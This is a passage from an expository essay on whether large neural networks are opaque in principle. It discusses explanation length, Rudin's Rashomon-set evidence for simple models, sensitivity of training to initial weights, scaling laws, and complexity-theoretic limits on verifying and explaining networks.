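Zerilli writes that there is "a sense in which" networks are opaque in principle, but supports this with a practical reason, that people find it "practically impossible" to disentangle the effects of many interacting inputs. Zerilli also compares networks to what the vision scientist David Marr called Type 2 phenomena in 1977. These are interactions that are their own simplest description, as Humphreys also put it in 2004. A trained network need not fit this description, though the coin-toss tree does.

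### Short explanations and faithful ones

If size causes inference-opacity, the natural remedy is a smaller model that behaves like the large one. Søgaard compares making such a model to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. In research on automatic summaries, shorter and freer versions also tend to contain more statements that the original does not support.

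Søgaard turns the choice into a formula. The best approximation is the one with the lowest value of

disagreement with the original + λ × number of nonzero parameters

where λ sets the price of each parameter. Suppose that on 1,000 test cases an approximation with 1,000 parameters disagrees with the original 20 times, and one with 10 parameters disagrees 100 times. At λ = 0.01, the scores are 30 and 100.1, so the larger approximation wins. At λ = 0.2, they are 220 and 102, and the smaller one wins. The formula does not say what λ should be, because that depends on how much error a person will accept for the sake of a shorter account.

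Existing methods fall well short of achieving both aims. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a million-parameter network would still have 50,000. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most, give much shorter explanations, but Søgaard cites research that found them unreliable. Rudin and colleagues add that the maps don't show how the network uses those parts, like an estate agent who says that a house's price comes from its roof and back garden without explaining how.

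An inexact explanation may still be useful. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* points to idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subjects but still help people understand them. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and goals is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. However, predicting what a network will do with an unfamiliar input requires knowing where the simplified explanation stops matching the network's behaviour.

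### Opaque compared with a doctor

People's decisions can be hard to explain too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, he suspects that they influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did. Psychologists have found that people's reports about their own reasons can be unreliable, and Mary may have forgotten the patients from whom she learned the association.

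A network's owner can print out its calculations and, with enough planning, keep a full record of its training, but a hospital can do neither for Mary. The owner can also change the eyebrows in a photograph and run the same network again, whereas Mary will remember the first consultation. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice, even though both are too complex for anyone to follow in full. Zerilli puts humans and deep networks in the same class.

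The comparison is useful against anyone who demands complete transparency from machines but not from doctors. Peters (2024) makes a similar argument in *Living with Uncertainty* against Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that scientists cannot take proper responsibility for the workings of opaque AI. Peters thinks they can, and that Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity. But a doctor's opacity does not explain how any network works. Patients and colleagues also have long experience of how doctors go wrong, and they cannot assume that a network will go wrong in the same ways.

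### Whether the size is needed

Cynthia Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that for a large class of problems, people need not choose between accuracy and simplicity. The statistician Leo Breiman had argued in 2001 that they must, because accurate prediction generally requires complex models. Rudin's main evidence is the Rashomon effect, Breiman's own term for his observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named it after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

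In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define the Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen family whose training error is within a small amount θ of the family's lowest. A large set may contain models with other desirable qualities, such as simplicity.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. The task was to use 23 features of people's credit histories to predict whether they would default on a loan.

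| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Decision tree with 7 endpoints | About 72% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many trees combined) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The additive model adds up scores from several small models. Its lead means little, because most results varied by two or three percentage points between test samples. But the neural network had no advantage over a tree small enough to fit on an index card, which a computer found in 8.1 seconds. FICO had supplied the data for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organisers thought no interpretable model would be as accurate as those.

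Rudin found a precedent in Bruce Hoadley's comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported that an interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception. COMPAS, the secret program US courts use to assess defendants, may need more than 130 inputs but, according to Rudin and colleagues, seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of variables.

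Noise explains much of this. If 70 out of 100 borrowers with identical records repay their loans, no model that uses only those records can predict more than 70 of the outcomes correctly. A complex model can fit chance outcomes in the training data, but they will not repeat with new borrowers. When its developers notice that it does worse on new cases, they switch to a simpler family of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured the share of models in a family that perform well, and found on 19 datasets that this share was larger in simpler families.

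A geometric argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose every complex model in a family has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. If several balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a simple model that performs well. The argument depends on the first assumption, which Rudin and colleagues consider reasonable for decision trees and most tables of data. They also point out that good models are scarce when noise-free answers come from a complicated function.

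Finding a simple model also does not explain the complex one. On the FICO data, scrambling one variable, an external estimate of risk, raised the error measure of the boosted trees by 18 per cent but that of the additive model by only 1 per cent. The two models were about equally accurate but relied on different information. A bank that replaced its network with the additive model would understand its new system without having learned how the network worked. Rudin and colleagues accept that approximating an already chosen model generally reduces accuracy.

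Replacement still has practical advantages. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview AIhub published in August 2026, Rudin described trying to predict faults in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the corrected models were more accurate than the black boxes.

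### Images and language

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a model can in principle label every such image correctly, and extra complexity can bring real gains. She acknowledges that "unimaginably complex neural network models" dominate image recognition and language processing. For images, researchers can sometimes keep the network and make its reasoning easier to follow. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* introduces AsymMirai, which predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from differences between her two breasts on a mammogram. It is nearly as accurate as the best models.

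Rudin's division between noisy and noise-free problems works less well for language. Many different words can follow the same sentence, so next-word prediction is noisy, yet larger models have generally been better at it. One likely reason is that, with enough text, chance differences average out, and a large model can learn rare patterns that a small one has no room for. Factual knowledge also takes up space, so a model that fits on an index card could not answer questions about thousands of people and places.

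A language model could still be readable, just as anyone can look up an entry in an encyclopaedia that is far too long to memorise. No one has proved that today's models are as small as they could be, but no small model is known to match large ones at language. For now, people therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model, as a bank often can. Rudin told AIhub that researchers have "no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because they do not know what interpretability means for such models.

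## Whether training is too complex to understand

People who cannot read a trained language model directly might still understand the process that made it, because engineers wrote the training procedure and it repeats one small step many times. But *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) argues that training is a complex system, like an ecosystem, and that this makes it hard to understand.

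Learning opacity is their term for the lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and what phenomena result. One such phenomenon is grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data produced the parameters.

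### Sensitivity to the start

A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule that turns each state into the next. For a network in training, the state is its current weights, the rule is the learning algorithm, and the environment is the training data. Stein and Raidl look for three properties that scientists associate with complex systems: sensitivity to the starting state, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment.

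Their example of the first is the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May popularised as a model of animal populations. If x is the population in one generation, as a share of the maximum, the next generation is

x' = 4x(1 − x)

From 0.51, the first step gives 4 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.9996, and the second gives 4 × 0.9996 × 0.0004 = 0.0016.

| Step | Starting at 0.51 | Starting at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
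| 0 | 0.5100 | 0.5200 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0254 |
| 4 | 0.0254 | 0.0990 |
| 5 | 0.0990 | 0.3568 |
| 6 | 0.3567 | 0.9180 |
| 7 | 0.9178 | 0.3012 |
| 8 | 0.3016 | 0.8419 |
| 9 | 0.8426 | 0.5325 |
| 10 | 0.5305 | 0.9958 |

After ten steps, one population is at 0.530 and the other at 0.996. The second column runs about one step ahead of the first, so the timing of the booms and crashes has changed more than their pattern. On average, a small error in the starting value roughly doubles with each step, so forecasting ten steps further ahead requires knowing that value to about three more decimal places. Nobody can measure a natural population or the atmosphere with unlimited precision.

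For networks, Stein and Raidl rely on studies of initialisation strategies. Before training, engineers draw the starting weights at random from a probability distribution, and the strategy determines which distribution they use. In experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in 2010, two strategies that differed only in the parameters of a uniform distribution led to test errors up to 12% apart in networks with the tanh activation function. Part of the reason is saturation. The slope of tanh falls from 1 at an input of 0 to about 0.01 at an input of 3, so training hardly changes the weights that feed a unit with a large input. In a 2015 study by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network trained with one strategy but failed to train at all with another.

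Stein and Raidl compare the 12% gap to five years of progress in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, where the winning error rate fell from 16% to 2.3%. The comparison conveys that the gap is large, but a percentage point of error on one task is not equivalent to a percentage point on another.

### Feedback and training data

The second property appears in the formula for a single training step:

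wᵢ(n+1) = wᵢ(n) − ε · gᵢ(w(n), x, y)

Here wᵢ(n) is the value of weight i after n steps, and ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The last factor, gᵢ, is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, for a training example x whose correct answer is y. The slope depends on w(n), the list of all the weights. Each weight's change therefore depends on all the other weights, and it alters their slopes at the next step.

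Even in a network with only two weights, the update to each weight depends on the other. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and is trained to output 1 when the input is 1. The squared error is (1 − ab)², its slope with respect to a is −2b(1 − ab), and its slope with respect to b is −2a(1 − ab). With a = 1, b = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises a by 0.018 and b by 0.18. The second step raises a by 0.040, more than twice as much, because b has grown.

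Predators and prey form such a loop, since each limits the other's numbers. In natural systems, feedback often prevents scientists from deriving a usable formula for how the parts behave, so they use simulations instead. Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may also be why nobody has a workable theory of how individual weights move in realistic networks. Researchers instead run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks that they favour the result they want, leave important concepts vague, or apply statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold.

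As for the third property, any learner should respond to its data, but networks can respond in ways that people do not foresee. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with easy examples such as squares and circles and then moving to more varied rectangles and ellipses. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on when they switched to the harder shapes. In a 2017 study by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, a change to one training image that was too small to see flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

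### What "irreducible" means here

Removing any of these properties would change how networks learn. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and that looking for ways to reduce opacity other than building interpretable models from the outset might be a "pipe dream".

This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Even if training always remains sensitive, people may come to understand it, so the opacity need not be permanent. Meteorologists can explain how a thunderstorm forms even though they cannot say where one will form next month.

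Stein and Raidl also deny that learning opacity comes from people's cognitive limitations. But they think sensitivity damages "pragmatic understanding", the ability to anticipate the general character of a result without doing the exact calculation, and how much a person can anticipate depends on what that person knows and which theories are available. They observe that engineers have few principled guidelines for choosing starting weights and often guess. This is the current state of the field, and it could change.

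### Changing one weight

The logistic map also differs from the evidence about initialisation. The map shows that a tiny change in the starting state can alter the outcome, whereas the 2010 and 2015 experiments compared whole strategies for setting every weight in the network. Stein and Raidl acknowledge this, writing that in networks the strategy matters more than the precise starting values. They consider a change in one parameter of a distribution to be small, but it can double every weight at once.

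Summers and Dinneen (2021) ran the stricter test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained an image classifier twice under identical conditions, except that they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can store. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41.27% of the test images correctly and the other 30.85%. By the end of training, they had reached 90.12% and 90.0%. Pairs of networks with different random starting weights disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images, and changing a single weight by this tiny amount caused roughly as much variation between runs.

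Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from training, copied a network partway through, altered one copy and trained both to the end. They then checked whether the loss rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, which would mean the copies had ended in different valleys of the loss landscape. Altering a single weight at the very start of training was enough to send the copies to different valleys. Reordering the hidden units to match did not put the copies in the same valley, so they had probably learned different functions, not the same function with its units in a different order.

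The same alteration had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes an early chaotic phase, in which a change of size 10⁻⁷ matters, followed by a non-chaotic one. Summers and Dinneen found almost as much variation between runs when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes. But they let the randomness continue to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues altered the weights once. The two teams also measured different outcomes.

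Training is thus sensitive in the strict sense, and these experiments are better evidence for it than the ones Stein and Raidl cite. The sensitivity affects which images a network gets wrong much more than how many it gets wrong. Engineers also cannot easily avoid it. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that training was fastest at the learning rates where nearly every starting point showed sensitivity.

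### Running it again

A researcher can restart a training run with one weight changed, whereas a meteorologist cannot rerun last week's weather with one gust of wind removed. The weights are digital, so there is no measurement error for the process to amplify. Some training software adds small random variations to run faster, and Summers and Dinneen report that switching them off in the library they tested made it about 15% slower. Stein and Raidl accept that researchers have a completely accurate description of the system, so they claim that sensitivity damages only pragmatic understanding.

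Repeating a run takes as much computation as the first run and produces another record of the steps, which is not the same as understanding it. People would understand more if they could predict the result without computing every step, and sensitivity does not rule this out either. The logistic map, for example, has a shortcut. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so one calculation gives the thousandth step, provided θ is known precisely enough. A system without any shortcut would be computationally irreducible, which is a different property from sensitivity.

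Feedback alone does not rule out a theory either. In the two-weight network, a² − b² stays almost constant if the steps are small. If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0.1, this quantity stays close to 0.99, and training stops when ab = 1. Solving these two equations gives the final weights, a ≈ 1.27 and b ≈ 0.79, without computing the individual steps. No one has a comparable solution for a language model.

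This network also has the other two properties. If both weights start at 0.01, training takes them to 1, and if both start at −0.01, it takes them to −1. The final weights are opposite, but the network computes the same function. A different target would lead to different weights. Since a network with only two weights can have all three properties, the presence of these properties cannot explain why a network with 400 billion parameters would be harder to understand than one with nine. Stein and Raidl would need evidence that the properties become stronger with size. A network's shape seems to affect its stability. Kwok and colleagues found a wide, shallow network more stable than a deeper one with a similar number of parameters, and Summers and Dinneen saw no such instability in models with a single layer.

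### Regularities in the loss

The logistic map is also orderly in one respect. From almost any starting value, x spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. It is therefore possible to predict how often the population will be high without being able to predict its size in generation 1,000.

Training has regularities of this kind, and the best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation spent on it. A widely used version, the Chinchilla law of 2022, is

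L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on new text, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small models. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. If α is 0.3, ten times as many parameters cut the second term in half. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula also indicates how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more data.

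Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this law on models that were larger than the ones used to fit it and had trained on more data. They compared it with a version of their own, which raises the sum of the two fractions to a power k so that size and data can interact:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

| Models to predict | Average error, Chinchilla law | Average error, version with k |
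|---|---|---|
| Seven models of up to 25 billion parameters | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Three models of up to 10.8 billion parameters, from a second collection | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| The same three, using only the cheapest small models to fit the law | 14.63% | 1.15% |

Laws of this kind also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, fitted a law to small runs and then trained five models with up to 113 times as much computation. The largest error in the predicted loss was 0.66%.

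The regularity extends to the course of training. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when models of different sizes each receive a suitable amount of training, their loss curves have the same shape once rescaled to end at the same point. In the best cases, the rescaled curves differed less between sizes than ordinary curves differ between random seeds. The curves no longer match if engineers adjust settings such as the learning rate badly as the model grows. Engineers can therefore use a mismatch to detect a problem, which gives them a little of the pragmatic understanding that Stein and Raidl find lacking.

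These laws summarize experiments, and nobody has derived them in general from the training procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating them as local empirical models because the slope varies between settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that they hold even for models with a few million parameters, but only with rigorous tuning and careful extrapolation. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), forecasts become less certain the further they extend beyond the test runs. Two formulas can also fit well but imply very different training choices. At the scale of the largest current models, Videau and colleagues' version and the Chinchilla law differ about a hundredfold on the best ratio of data to parameters.

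A scaling law also depends on engineers keeping the same methods, but their methods change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A law fitted to the company's earlier methods would not have predicted the change.

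### Which abilities, and when

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that accompanied OpenAI's figures, describes pretraining as a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than the techniques built on top of it. The loss is easy to measure, but it is an average over all kinds of text, so it may barely change when a model gains a new ability. For example, a test set of a million tokens might include 1,000 that are answers to sums. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.1, the average falls by only 0.0049. That is about 0.25% of a total loss of 2, which is smaller than any of the forecasting errors in the table above.

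*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) supports this for individual tasks. Total loss can fall smoothly as models grow, but its experiments show that some abilities improve steadily, others level off and some get worse. No simple formula covers all of these patterns. A neural network trained on the records of earlier models made better predictions, with an average error of 1.99% in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks. The network does not explain the abilities it forecasts, and because it needs past scores, it cannot forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test.

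*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of later training, as the Claude Sonnet models showed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives another example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for a narrower use, forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

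### Regularities inside the network

Scaling laws describe behaviour, so a person could know them perfectly without understanding anything about how any network works. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, looked for a similar regularity in what networks represent internally.

The task was to predict a sequence of the letters A, B and C. A simple random process with three hidden states produced the letters, and the network received only the letters. The best possible predictor keeps track of how likely each state is. Suppose state 1 produced an A 80% of the time and the other two states each did so 10% of the time. Someone who initially considered the three states equally likely and then saw an A would give state 1 a probability of 80%. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, called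 a simplex.

Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small transformers, the type of network used for language models, with about 142,000 parameters each, and at intervals during training fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to reconstruct the ideal beliefs. Over 10 million steps, the probe's error fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training divided the error by about the same factor. The excess error of the network's predictions fell similarly. Both trends are averages over runs with different random seeds, so this aspect of the internal structure developed regularly on average, even though training is sensitive to its starting point.

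In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the probe's error stopped falling, rose again and began to level off, possibly because the network was approaching a representation slightly different from the ideal. In the same way, a number that climbs slowly towards 1.01 gets closer to 1, passes it, and ends up 0.01 away. Farrugia-Roberts notes that a simple version of this explanation does not fit the measurements exactly, and that the study has not shown that better representations cause better predictions. The study also varied only the length of training, and did not test what happens as networks gain parameters. Researchers knew in advance what to look for in this task, which they rarely do in a language model.

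### Borrowing from physics

Stein and Raidl end by suggesting that researchers look for the right level of "coarse-graining", or leaving out detail, for studying machine learning. If that worked, it would reduce the opacity that they suspect may be irreducible. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to coarse-grain using renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe one system at several scales.

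For example, suppose each tiny magnet in a row influences only its neighbours, and the correlation between neighbouring magnets is 0.5. If a physicist ignores every second magnet, the correlation between the remaining neighbours is 0.5², or 0.25. Repeating the step gives 0.0625 and then about 0.004. At that scale the magnets are almost independent, so the physicist can leave their influence on each other out of the description. Physicists call an influence "irrelevant" if it shrinks as the description becomes coarser and "relevant" if it grows. The method thus gives a reason for ignoring a detail and an estimate of the resulting error.

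Greenspan and colleagues want similar estimates for neural networks. They point to sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into features. A small autoencoder may find a single feature for scientists, while a larger one finds separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Researchers currently choose the level of detail by setting the autoencoder's size, and they cannot be sure that this level matches any at which the network organises information.

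Magnets in a row have an obvious scale, the distance between them, but a network has several possible scales, including the length of a passage of text and the strength of a pattern in the network's activity. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks meet the strict conditions of the physical theory, and their paper sets out a research programme, not a finished method. To provide the worst-case guarantees in the paper's title, the method would have to limit the effect of the discarded details on every input that matters, because a detail that makes no difference on average could still determine how a model responds to one unusual request.

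## What mathematics rules out

Mathematics offers the most promising support for the claim that large networks are unknowable in principle, because a theorem can cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several limits on what anyone can explain or check. Most of these limits concern exact explanations, or methods that work for every possible network.

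### Counting explanations

A computer can store any written explanation as a string of bits (zeros and ones). There is one empty string, two strings of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of at most k bits. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this count to put an upper limit on how many functions short programs can compute.

A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Suppose each setting computes a different function. A 300-page book contains about 600,000 characters, or 4.8 million bits, so there are fewer than 2^4,800,001 possible explanations of that length or less. At most one setting in 2^11,199,999 can therefore have a complete and exact explanation that fits in the book. By the same count, at most one setting in 512 can have such an explanation that is even ten bits shorter than the weights themselves.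 Larger networks have more settings, but the number of possible books stays the same, so a book can explain an even smaller fraction of them.

Some settings compute the same function. For example, reordering the 1,000 hidden units in a layer gives about 2^8,530 equivalent settings. But dividing 2^16,000,000 by that number still leaves far more functions than there are short explanations.

The counting argument is much weaker when applied to trained networks, because it is about most settings and training does not pick a setting at random. Almost none of the possible settings produce a network that can read handwriting or write a sentence, so trained networks are a tiny, unusual minority. Counting cannot show whether these networks are among the few with short explanations.

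Some large networks probably have short exact descriptions. If the software adds no random variation of its own, the training code, the data and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices) together determine every weight. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, so in principle a modest program and a seed could describe its millions of weights exactly. That description would be short and exact, but nobody could tell from it why the network prefers one move to another.

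An explanation can also be useful without being exact. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, it would be a program for the model that is shorter than the model's shortest program, which is a contradiction.

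An error on a single input may have no practical effect. The digit reader of 1989 took images of 16 by 16 pixels, and with 256 shades of grey there are about 10^616 such images, nearly all of which look like static. An explanation could be wrong about one of these images and still be right about every digit anyone will ever write. Rao also shows that explanations restricted to a relevant range of inputs can be much simpler than complete ones, and that a simple function always has an equally simple exact explanation.

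Rao also gives a bound for smooth functions, whose output changes gradually with the input. One way to describe such a function is to divide the space of inputs into small boxes and list one value for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 boxes and 256 inputs need 10^256. Rao concludes that explanations of models with many inputs must grow exponentially. But the digit reader had 256 inputs, and its 9,760 parameters already describe it exactly. Some smooth functions also avoid this growth, since "always 5" describes a constant function exactly, however many inputs it has.

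Rao argues from these results that no system of regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-readable explanations and negligible error together. The theorem about a single differing input does not establish this alone, because one error among 10^616 images is negligible by any ordinary standard.

### Performance and the length of explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that no model that performs well in a complex environment can have an explanation that is both short enough to interpret and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision.

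The reasoning resembles sending a message. Suppose a colleague has a question x and you want to send the right answer y. You could send the explanation, which lets your colleague reconstruct the model's probabilities, and then a code for y that uses short labels for likely answers. An answer with a probability of 1/8 takes about 3 bits, and in general the label takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y. The whole message cannot be shorter than the shortest program that produces y from x. Apart from some smaller terms, this gives

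−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of y given x

A good model gives right answers a high probability, so the first term is small. If the answers are complex, the explanation then has to be long.

For a single answer, however, the inequality sets only a low minimum length for the explanation. A program can always print an answer word for word, so the answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation of a one-page answer to be much longer than a page, and for a yes-or-no decision the minimum is close to zero.

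A faithful explanation has to contain more information when it covers many answers at once. Suppose a model knows the birth dates of a million people born in the same century. Specifying one of the century's 36,525 days takes about 15 bits, so if the dates follow no pattern, a completely faithful explanation needs about 15 million bits. Nobody could memorise that much. But the explanation might be one page on how the network looks up a name, followed by a table of dates. Suzuki and Wang assume that an excessively long explanation is uninterpretable whatever it contains, and by that standard a telephone directory would be uninterpretable too.

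They also point out that nobody can in practice compute how complex a real environment is, so the claim that no short program could write as well as a large language model remains a hypothesis, though a plausible one. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They leave the limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

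### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, seems to rule out far more. As *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) states it, no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some computable functions have it and others lack it, such as "doubles every number".

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program doubles numbers would make this possible. For any program P and input w, we can write a new program that first runs P on w and, if P stops, doubles the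 number the user enters. The new program doubles numbers if P stops on w, and otherwise never produces an output. Checking whether it doubles numbers would therefore determine whether P stops on w, so no algorithm can do this check for every program.

An ordinary trained network performs a fixed number of steps and stops, unlike an arbitrary program, which may run forever. The digit reader also has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could in principle test any property of its behaviour by trying all 10^616 images. No computer will ever do this, but Rice's theorem is about what an algorithm could do with unlimited time, so it does not rule out such a test. A language model likewise chooses each token from a finite vocabulary after reading a text of limited length.

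Engineers can connect a model to external memory and let it run indefinitely. If the memory has no limit, the combined system may be able to run any program. Rice's theorem would then rule out a single method for checking any nontrivial property of behavior across all such systems. Proofs about individual systems would still be possible, just as programmers can prove properties of particular programs.

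*Mechanized Foundations* anticipates the objection that Rice's theorem does not apply to a restricted system. It replies that the outside world is not a formal system, so tasks that concern it, such as judging whether an output is correct, remain undecidable however the deep learning system is restricted. This may well be a serious problem for anyone who wants to guarantee a system's good behaviour, but it needs a separate argument, because Rice's theorem is about formal programs.

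### Checking what a network will do

Engineers cannot use a check that requires unlimited time. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

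Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A typical check asks whether any input within certain limits leads to an output within certain limits. The proof translates a well-known NP-complete logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how single units can do the work of logical operations when the inputs are 0 or 1:

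NOT a = max(0, 1 − a)

a AND b = max(0, a + b − 1)

The second formula is hidden unit h2 of the network for "exclusive or". With enough of these units, a network can represent any logic puzzle, and finding an input that makes the network output 1 solves the puzzle.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Fixing which of them pass their input on and which output zero makes the network linear and the check easy. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n such combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

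Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which were prototypes for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Their program puts off deciding the state of each ReLU and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough for it to settle the rest. In under eight hours, the program proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in a certain situation with another aircraft directly ahead. It took about four and a half days to prove another property for 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network gave inconsistent advice, which the team planned to correct by retraining.

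These proofs cover every input in the specified range, including inputs that nobody has tested. They give reliable knowledge of networks that Katz and colleagues call incomprehensible to humans. But a network with 300 ReLUs is very small compared with a modern language model, and the team could prove the most demanding property, stability for all inputs at once, only for small networks. Researchers are still extending the method, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

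### Explaining one decision

Barceló and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to explanations. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application made up of yes-or-no answers. The applicant might ask for the smallest number of answers they would have to change to get the loan. Or they might ask for a "sufficient reason", a set of answers that guarantees rejection whatever the other answers are. They could also ask how many ways of completing a partly filled form would lead to approval.

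The network for "exclusive or" is small enough to answer all three at a glance. With x1 on and x2 off, the output is 1. Changing either input changes the output, the only sufficient reason includes both inputs, and if only x1 is fixed, one of the two possible completions gives 1. For larger models, the difficulty depends on the type of model and the question:

| Question | Decision tree | Single linear unit | Network with hidden layers |
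|---|---|---|---|
| Do at most k changes reverse the decision? | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k answers? | NP-complete | In P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of answers a sufficient reason? | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions lead to approval? | In P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, but a computer can quickly check a "no" answer rather than a "yes". Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P is the class of counting problems corresponding to NP.

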